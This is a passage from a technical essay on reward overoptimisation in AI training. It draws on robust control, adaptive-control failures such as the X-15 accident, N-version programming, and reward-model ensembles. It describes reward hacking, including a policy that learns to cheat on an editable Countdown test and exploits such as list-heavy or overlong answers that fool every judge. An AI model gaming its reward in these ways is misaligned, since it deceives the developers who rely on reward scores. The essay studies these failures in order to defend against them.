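The g² term under the root removes the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy, since the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy and cannot penalise that part. The right-hand side is the exact minimum over the set, and the max-min policy maximises it.

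Here are the guarantees for four policies when r is 0.8.

| Policy | Proxy gain g | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, earlier bound | Guaranteed true gain, exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 5 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| B | 1.8 | 12 | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| C | 1.0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| D | 2.0 | 7 | +0.52 | +0.56 |

For policy A, the exact minimum is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × √(5 − 2.25), or about 0.2. Policy B has the higher proxy score, but it moved so far from the reference policy to get it that it might have lost true reward. Under the most favourable reward in the set, B's true gain would be 3.2, against 2.2 for A. A developer who insists on a guaranteed gain has to choose A and give up the chance of B's larger one.

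Both bounds are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), which is 2.08 when r is 0.8 and χ² is 12. The max-min method therefore cannot certify an improvement that the earlier bound would miss, but it can choose a different policy. The earlier bound is slightly higher for D than for C, while the exact minimum is clearly higher for C, whose movement follows only the proxy.

Liu and colleagues also derive a formula for the adversary's reward. Let P(b) be the standardised proxy reward of behaviour b, and let L(b) = μ(b)/μ₀(b), which is how many times more often the trained policy shows b than the reference policy does. With the mean set to 0 and the variance to 1, the formula simplifies to

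R(b) = r·P(b) − √(1 − r²) · (L(b) − 1 − g·P(b)) / √(χ² − g²)

The first term supplies the required correlation, and the second lowers the reward for any behaviour that has become more common than its proxy score would explain.

In the editable test from the Countdown task, suppose the reference policy solves 50% of problems honestly, fails on 49% and cheats on 1%. The proxy rewards honest solutions and cheats equally, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.98. A policy that always solves the problem honestly and one that always cheats both earn the maximum proxy reward. The honest policy has a guaranteed true gain of +0.92. For the cheating policy, L is 100 and χ² is 99, and the guarantee is −1.00, which equals its actual change in true reward. The method can distinguish the two policies without access to the true reward only because the reference policy cheats less often than it solves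 problems honestly.

The max-min policy in this example still cheats on about 2% of problems. The uncertainty set contains a mirror-image reward, equally well correlated with the proxy, under which cheating scores far higher than honest work. Correlation alone can't rule that reward out, so the policy gets the best worst-case reward by keeping the reference policy's ratio of cheats to honest solutions.

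### Rewards built from known features

Structured uncertainty helps control engineers avoid preparing for errors that cannot happen. Liu and colleagues do something similar in a linear variant, which assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. The adversary can then change only the weights. On the simulated motorway, the proxy's features are speed, acceleration and headway (the gap between cars).

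A developer can easily read the worst-case weights and use them to decide which part of a reward to check. For the ordinary max-min policy on the motorway, nearly all the weight fell on headway.

The linear variant was also the only method tested with a positive guarantee against the worst weights on the proxy's own features. Its guaranteed gain was +0.20 on the motorway and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. But the motorway proxy used speed where the true reward used journey time, and the pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the true reward's features, the linear variant's guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

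### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the motorway, pandemic and glucose simulators, a small grid world and a language model. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. For the language model, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. ORPO and the max-min method both need an estimate of L, which in the simulators comes from a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The original ORPO trained this network little, so the comparison includes a version that trains it more thoroughly.

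The table gives the true reward in each environment's own units. It gives the worst-case gain in standard deviations under the reference policy, excluding behaviour that the method identified as new to that policy.

| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: ORPO, more training | True reward: max-min | Worst-case gain: ORPO | Worst-case gain: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
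| Motorway | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not applicable | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies had better worst-case rewards than the original ORPO in every environment, sometimes by a factor of thousands. ORPO had a higher average true reward in three of the five environments, but this comparison favours it somewhat because its penalty weight was chosen using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. In the other two, ORPO with a better-trained network almost matched the max-min method, so most of the improvement in average reward there probably came from estimating L more accurately. The linear variant had the best average result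 in the pandemic simulator, at −9.9.

The worst-case figures are also less reassuring than the comparison with ORPO suggests. A policy identical to the reference policy has a g and a χ² of zero, so its worst-case gain is exactly 0. By that criterion, every max-min policy in the table is worse than no training. A true solution to the max-min problem could not have a negative worst-case gain, because the reference policy is always available. The training therefore stopped well short of the theoretical optimum, or the estimates of L were too poor to find it. The true rewards still improved in all five environments, which suggests that the actual reward was much milder than the adversary's.

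Performance also depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues report results for four simulated environments at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. The max-min policy beat the reference policy in only 13 of these 36 cases. On the motorway, it beat the reference policy at 0.3 and 0.4, but fell slightly below it at 0.5 and scored −1,428 at 0.1. In theory, a low r should make the method cautious and keep the policy close to the reference, so a score that far below the reference policy's −1,004 is further evidence that the training did not solve the stated problem. ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of the 36 cases, although the corresponding penalties covered only a narrow range.

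### Where the uncertainty set comes from

A control engineer can drive the real plant at many frequencies, measure how far its response differs from the model's at each one, and size the uncertainty set to cover those errors. Liu and colleagues had no equivalent measurement. They trained a policy for each value of r and chose the value that gave the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for the motorway and 0.9 for the glucose simulator. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r. Choosing it by the resulting guarantee is especially awkward, because a guarantee calculated for one value doesn't show whether the true reward has that correlation.

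If people can supply the true reward for some of the reference policy's behaviour, a developer can estimate r and use the lower end of its confidence interval, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Suppose 100 labelled samples give a correlation of 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using 0.72 instead of 0.8 turns policy A's guaranteed gain of 0.21 into a possible loss of 0.08. With 400 samples, the lower end would be 0.76, and policy A would still have a guaranteed gain. Collecting 400 labels is feasible for many tasks.

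Rare exploits are harder to allow for. Suppose the reference policy in the Countdown example cheats on only 0.1% of problems and still solves half of them honestly. A sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no cheats. If it contains none, the proxy and the true reward agree on every answer, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears. A policy that always cheats then appears to have a guaranteed gain of about +1, but at the actual correlation of 0.998 the guarantee is −1. In NASA's example of a slow controller, by contrast, a 10% increase in the assumed model error reduces the tolerance only from 3.3 to 3.0. A single correlation coefficient is a poor summary of rare, large errors, which training makes common.

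The correlation also places no limit on the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low without affecting r, so strictly speaking, any policy that does something new has an unlimited worst case. Liu and colleagues therefore left unseen behaviour out of the worst-case figures and reported its frequency separately. On the motorway, the original ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on unseen behaviour, and the max-min policy spent none. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the network flagged no unseen behaviour for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that the network may have missed some.

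A developer who wants the full guarantee must therefore forbid any behaviour that the reference policy never produces, even if it would be an improvement. This restriction is mild when training mainly makes existing good behaviour more frequent, but severe when training is meant to find solutions that the reference policy cannot produce.

Liu and colleagues suggest minimising regret when r is unknown. For each possible r, the developer would calculate how far a policy's worst-case return falls short of the best worst-case return that any policy could achieve at that r, and then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is the minimax difference that Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed for classifiers, applied to the size of the uncertainty set. Liu and colleagues have not tested it. They also suggest using the adversary's rewards to decide which questions to put to human reviewers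 during training. Their current method fixes the proxy, the reference policy and r before training begins, so it cannot use later evidence from the policy's behaviour to correct a mistaken set.

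## Stability failures in controllers that learn

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, using the errors it observes. Engineers use one when the system being controlled varies too much for fixed parameters, as an aircraft does when it climbs into thinner air. These adjustments can take the controller outside the conditions for which its designers calculated a stability margin. Similarly, reward training can move a policy away from the outputs on which a developer measured the reward's errors.

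### A proof that seemed to make margins unnecessary

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer writes down a reference model, which describes how an ideal plant would respond to each command. The controller then adjusts its gains to make the real plant behave like the model. Suppose the plant and the reference model are

dy/dt = −y + 2u

dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r

where y is the plant's output, u the control, yₘ the model's output and r the command. The controller applies u = kr − Ky. With k = 1.5 and K = 1, the plant would match the model exactly, but a designer who doesn't know the plant's coefficients can't calculate those values. The controller finds its own gains from the error e = y − yₘ:

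dk/dt = −γre and dK/dt = γye

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, define a quantity that combines the error with the distance of the gains from their ideal values:

V = e² + (2/γ) · ((k − 1.5)² + (K − 1)²)

Differentiating V and substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −6e². V therefore never increases, so neither the error nor the gains can grow without limit. This holds for every positive γ, no matter how fast the controller adapts.

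By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved similar results for a wide class of plants. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) pointed out that the proofs all assumed the designer knew how many poles and zeros the plant had, which amounts to knowing the form of its equations. With that knowledge, the designer could keep the lag in the error loop below a quarter of a cycle. Corrections could then never arrive late enough to reinforce the error, whatever the gain, so a gain margin seemed unnecessary.

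### Two fast poles

The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues adds two poles to the plant above:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra poles are at −15 ± 2j. Their effects die away about 15 times as fast as the plant's main response and barely oscillate, so an engineer might reasonably leave them out of the model. The simulations started with K = 0.65 and k = 1.14. If the gains stayed fixed, the loop would be stable until K exceeded about 17, which is a gain margin of 26, compared with the usual requirement of 2.

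The team then let the controller adapt while it followed the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop with its extra poles delays a wave by exactly half a cycle. The failure develops in four steps:

1. The plant cannot match the reference model at this frequency, so the error contains a wave of 16.1 radians per second.
2. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by r and y, which contain waves of the same frequency. The product of two such waves generally has a nonzero average, so the gains climb steadily.
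3. The controller multiplies r and y by the growing gains, which puts a growing wave of the same frequency into the control signal. In effect, adaptation amplifies the error by a factor that increases with time.
4. The rest of the loop returns this wave half a cycle late, so the correction adds to the error. The loop also shrinks the wave to about 6% of its size, so instability begins once adaptation amplifies it more than about 16 times.

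This explanation is partly heuristic, but the simulation results matched it. The gains were still at values that would have been safe if held constant. With the command changed to 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, for which the lag is only 133 degrees, the loop stayed stable.

### Drift under a small disturbance

A disturbance can cause instability even without an unlucky frequency. Suppose the command is zero and a sensor reads too high by a constant amount d. Once the plant settles, the sensor reading is d/(1 + 2K), and the controller treats it as an error. K then grows at the rate

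dK/dt = γd² / (1 + 2K)²

which is always positive. With γ and d both equal to 1, K passes 17 after about two hours and the loop becomes unstable. Until then the controller seems to be improving, because the reading falls from 0.43 to 0.03. The plant's true output meanwhile moves from −0.57 to −0.97, since the controller is working to cancel the sensor's mistake. Proxy and true reward can separate in the same way during reward training.

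Rohrs and colleagues reported instability in simulations with a constant disturbance and with waves at 5 and 16.1 radians per second. The paper gives the sizes of these disturbances as a few millionths. By the formula above, a constant disturbance that small would take millions of years to cause instability, so the printed sizes are probably wrong. A smaller disturbance slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

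The paper concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) says this led to an "ideological controversy" and credits Karl Johan Åström and Brian Anderson with a thorough explanation of the failures.

One reply is that the inputs were badly chosen. A command at 16.1 radians per second varies more than five times as fast as the reference model can follow, but a constant command carries too little information. The plant settles at the commanded value whenever 2k = 1 + 2K, which holds for the ideal gains and also for k = 17.5 and K = 17, so the steady error is the same for the safe pair and the dangerous one. A slowly varying command, at frequencies where the simple model is accurate, would let the controller identify both gains.

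Rohrs and colleagues accepted that restricting the commands would help, but a designer can't choose the disturbances. Someone with enough control over the inputs could therefore have avoided the failure. The objection to the proofs still stands, because real plants have extra poles and disturbances, and the proofs covered neither.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which worked differently from the kind Rohrs and colleagues studied. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 was designed to raise its gain until the control system was about to oscillate, then keep the gain at that level, so it operated with almost no gain margin. It flew 65 times and was very reliable, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain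 system for flights out of the atmosphere.

The MH-96 detected excessive gain by a small, fast oscillation in its own signals. A large, slow command from the pilot could saturate the electronics and hide that oscillation, and the gain would then rise too far. The aircraft used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a saturated pitch control could leave no capacity for roll control. NASA reports two flights on which this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

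On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the accident to an experiment in a wingtip pod. Managers had not required environmental tests of the equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. A minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

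Warning lights came on, and Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers. As the aircraft drifted in yaw, ground controllers had signs of trouble but kept telling him that the flight looked good. He had switched the main attitude display to a rarely used mode and probably read it as if it were in the normal one. He then took manual control of the thrusters without disengaging the MH-96, and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

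The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 adaptive controller began to oscillate, moving the control surfaces at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation. The original board also suspected vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended screening pilots for it. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments.

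A later simulation tested whether a modern adaptive controller could have handled the fault. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky modeled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, while a newer design that bounds its parameters and accounts for saturation completed the flight. Their conclusion that the newer design would have flown every X-15 mission safely goes beyond their evidence. They worked from radio transcripts without flight recordings, and Barshi and colleagues describe electrical noise and intermittent controls, which differ from the steady loss in one surface that the simulation used.

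### Limits on adaptation

In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen reduces the usual remedies to two ideas, limiting the adaptive parameters and damping their changes. The table shows what several of these remedies do in the drift example, with a constant sensor error of 1 throughout and γ = 1 in every row except the second.

| Change to the controller | Effect on K | Cost |
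|---|---|---|
| None | Passes 17 after 2 hours | |
| Adapt ten times more slowly | Passes 17 after 20 hours | Slower response to real changes |
| Never let K exceed 8 | Stops at 8, leaving a gain margin of about 2 | The designer must know a safe limit |
| Pause adaptation when the error is below 0.5 | Stays at 0.65 | Small real errors remain |
| Subtract 0.01K from dK/dt | Settles at about 2.6 | Pulls K away from correct values too |

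The last change, called leakage or sigma modification, pulls the learner back towards a chosen starting point, as a KL penalty does. A variant, e-modification, makes the pull proportional to the size of the error. Nguyen reports that both versions can stabilise the Rohrs plant, but that designers choose the strength of the pull ad hoc.

Slower adaptation only postpones the drift, but it helps the controller withstand delays. As adaptation gets faster, the delay a standard model-reference controller can tolerate shrinks towards zero. In one of Nguyen's simulations, an extra delay of 0.002 seconds made a fast-adapting controller unstable. With Nguyen's own form of damping, the loop tolerated a delay of 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 instead of 1.

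Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the plant's output didn't solve the problem, and that filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which an input becomes dangerous. L1 adaptive control filters the control signal instead, so the controller can estimate errors quickly without sending fast commands to the plant. Xargay and colleagues, who include developers of L1 control and a contributor to the 1982 counterexample, recreated the Rohrs problem on a small drone by adding artificial dynamics to its turn-rate control. Their L1 controller remained stable in simulation and in flight. Some of the older modifications also restored stability, but the team argues that they provide no systematic way to predict the response or set the design.

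NASA's Space Launch System combines several of these limits. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes a version in which the adaptive part multiplies the gain of a conventional controller by a factor between 0.5 and 2, limits that match the usual required gain margin. The factor rises when the rocket responds sluggishly, falls when the control signal contains fast oscillations, and otherwise returns to 1.

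The reviewers calculated how much the factor could vary over time without making the nominal rocket unstable. They also tried to prove stability with a function like V, but they managed this for only part of the algorithm, and only after altering the design on paper. Ordinary simulations added little evidence because the conventional controller handled the simulated conditions and the adaptive part hardly acted. The team had to construct extreme cases to test the adaptive part.

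### Margins for a policy in training

Rohrs's loop started with a gain margin of 26 and became unstable even though the plant never changed. The editable test in the Countdown task also stayed the same when an honest model learned to cheat on it. A developer should therefore treat a reward's margin as valid only for the policy on which it was measured, and measure it again after each substantial round of training.

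Bounded updates carry over to reward design too, provided that the developer examines the whole range they permit. Engineers can try every multiplier from 0.5 to 2. A KL limit allows too many policies to test them all, so a developer has to sample the dangerous ones, for instance by training trial policies up to the limit and checking their best-scoring outputs by hand. Testing only the starting policy would be like running only the rocket simulations in which the adaptive part hardly acted. The counterpart of pausing adaptation is ignoring reward differences smaller than the reward's known error. This would reduce drift towards slightly overrated answers but wouldn't stop an exploit with a large score advantage.

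Reward training has an advantage over adaptive flight control because developers often stop training before they release a model. They can then test the finished policy, just as an engineer can measure ordinary margins once a controller's gains are fixed. They lose this advantage if the model keeps learning from its users. The MH-96 also shows the danger of relying on one warning signal to decide how far adaptation may go. If a developer uses an automatic exploit detector to decide when to stop training, the detector needs retesting too, because the policy may learn exploits that the detector misses.

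The stability proofs don't carry over to reward design. The calculation with V works because the terms for the unknown gains cancel exactly, which happens only if the plant's equation has the assumed form. Nobody has such an equation for how the quality of a language model's answer depends on its text. The linear variant of Liu and colleagues' method comes closest, but it lost its positive guarantees when its assumed features were wrong.

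## Redundant software and reward-model ensembles

Engineers who cannot make one component reliable enough often install three and use the majority result. A developer can do something similar by scoring each output with several reward models instead of one. The extra models help less the more often they all make the same mistake.

### Voting among independent parts

Suppose that three computers process the same input and the system uses the majority answer. If each computer fails with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail, which has a probability of

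3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, three such computers would give a wrong majority on about 3 in a million inputs, and five would do so on about 1 in 100 million.

The calculation works for hardware failures such as a burnt-out chip, which seldom affect two machines at once. It doesn't work for programming mistakes, because three copies of a program give the same wrong answer to the same input. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed running a different program on each computer. In their method, called N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method's "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, was that independently written versions would rarely make similar errors at the same point.

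Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that keeping the teams apart does not make their failures independent. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers who would get input x wrong. Two programmers who never meet both get x wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the formula would have only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a tenth of programs fail on each of these, and that none fail on the rest. On average, one program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

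### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of independence in 1986. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass tests on 200 typical inputs to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits was wrong.

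The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

A common-mode error is one that all members of a redundant group share, so voting cannot remove it. Most of the coincident failures in the experiment involved only a few programs, so voting still helped. A group of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted only about 1.5 failures in a million, underestimating the group's failure rate by a factor of about 27.

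Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies with published failure rates, and that nobody had compared development methods in a controlled experiment.

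The critics also cited a later UCLA study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Only two of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults measured the wrong thing. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs, but they affected the same inputs. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided.

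The critics thought the task was too small for real diversity because its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less freedom to write different programs.

The best evidence came from a NASA experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. A group that included Kelly ran the programs on about 921,000 inputs and also found that their failures were not independent. A better process might still reduce shared failures, but this result makes it hard to blame the 1986 finding on careless students. Knight and Leveson argued only that nobody should rely on N-version programming for ultra-high reliability, and did not reject it altogether.

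### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They produced 69 programs using five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-input screen. The table compares the two experiments, each of which used a million inputs.

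| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures, one program | 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | 40 | 131 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |

Voting reduced the agents' failures by a factor of three and the students' by a factor of about 17. It helped the agents less because, although they had fewer coincident failures, each one involved many more programs. On an input where at least two programs failed, an average of 31% of all possible groups of three gave a wrong majority, compared with about 3% in 1986. That 31% corresponds to around 18 of the 48 programs failing at once.

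Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same bugs appeared across languages and agent systems. Even so, 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures, and the team considers the method useful in practice.

Programs that look different may still fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that research on model-written code has measured differences in syntax and meaning, which do not show whether the programs fail independently.

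### Three ways to combine reward models

A group of reward models that score the same outputs is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ:

- mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- worst member: the lowest of R₁ to Rₖ
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · (variance of the scores)

The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table shows the three rules with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

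| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst member | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.52 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model badly overrates above the good answer, while the other two rules do not. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above the good one. Worst-member scoring protects only against errors that at least one member avoids, and it penalises a good answer that a single member underrates.

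Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models use the same scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns differences between answers to the same prompt, so its scores for that prompt can all be shifted by any constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

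### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

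With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, worst-member and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimisation, but mean scoring overoptimised when the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold score compared with a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, worst-member and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

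Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human raters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 candidates, their highest-scoring candidates differed more than half the time.

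The team could therefore compare ensembles whose members shared pretraining with those whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, the selected summaries beat those from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Ensembles also did better when a separate language model was used for evaluation, but this evaluation detected more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

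Some exploits survived in every ensemble. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human-rated assistant data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and less numerically detailed when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs far from the rated examples, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

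The two studies are compatible. Coste and colleagues' proxies differed mainly in how they fitted noisy labels, and averaging or caution removes errors of that kind. Their experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, optimisation converges to the policy that is best under the biased average.

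### The effective number of judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much a shared error limits an ensemble. They use "judge" for any model that scores outputs, including reward models and prompted language models. Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

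σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, the first term shrinks to zero but the second approaches ρ. The expression equals the variance for J_eff independent judges, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent judges, and 100 judges are equivalent to 100 / 50.5 ≈ 2.0. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 5 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Upper limit |
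|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for groups of similar respondents. Afrin and Shihab connect it to selection. If the errors have light tails and average zero for each judge, the ensemble overrates the best-scoring of K outputs by an expected amount of at most

σ · √(2 ln K / J_eff)

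For 1,000 outputs, the limit is 3.7σ with a single judge. If the correlation between judges (ρ) is 0.5, the limit falls to 2.9σ with five judges and 2.6σ with 100. With 100 independent judges, it would be 0.4σ.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among judges, which developers often treat as a warning sign, measures only the errors that the judges don't share. Each judge's error can be written as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the judges and uⱼ is specific to judge j. Disagreement is the spread of the scores around their average, and subtracting that average cancels c. Averaging the scores reduces the uⱼ but leaves c unchanged. Judges can therefore agree completely on an answer that they all overrate, or disagree a lot about one whose average score is correct.

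More sophisticated statistics can't detect an error that all the judges share from the scores alone. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and every judge overrated it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation based only on them must give the same result. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies between answers. To distinguish the two cases, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

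They call such outside evidence an anchor. If a developer measures every judge against the same noisy anchor, the anchor's noise looks like an error that the judges share. In one simulation with four judges, the true variance of their average error was 0.625, but it appeared to be 1.626 when measured against an anchor with a noise variance of 1.

A second anchor can correct this. The developer calculates the judges' average error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results. If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, the noise cancels. In the simulation, the corrected estimate was 0.623. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two similar language models are likely to make related errors.

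### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited five open reward models from three model families. They first used a sixth reward model, from another family, as the anchor for measuring error. By this measure, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, though the true number may be higher because noise in a single anchor looks like error the judges share. A single judge overrated its top-scoring answer out of 32 by 1.19 units when one model wrote the answers and by 1.27 when another did. Using four judges cut these errors by 33% and 46%, to 0.80 and 0.69. The quality gap between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%.

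A second audit used school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for about 37% of the problems. The best single judge selected a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, the average of all five judges for 10.0%, and worst-member scoring for 10.8%, so even the ensemble failed on most of the problems that had a correct answer available. No combination rule was reliably better than the plain average. The five judges together selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

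These audits also show that a guarantee needs a lot of outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of checked answers to calculate a limit on the ensemble's selection error. The limit was valid but useless, because it was as large as the entire scoring range. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

A learned anchor may be a poor substitute for an exact check. The team compared two anchors from different families, and the anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer who audits an ensemble of chatbot judges could reach quite different conclusions depending on the anchor.

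### Correlated errors across companies

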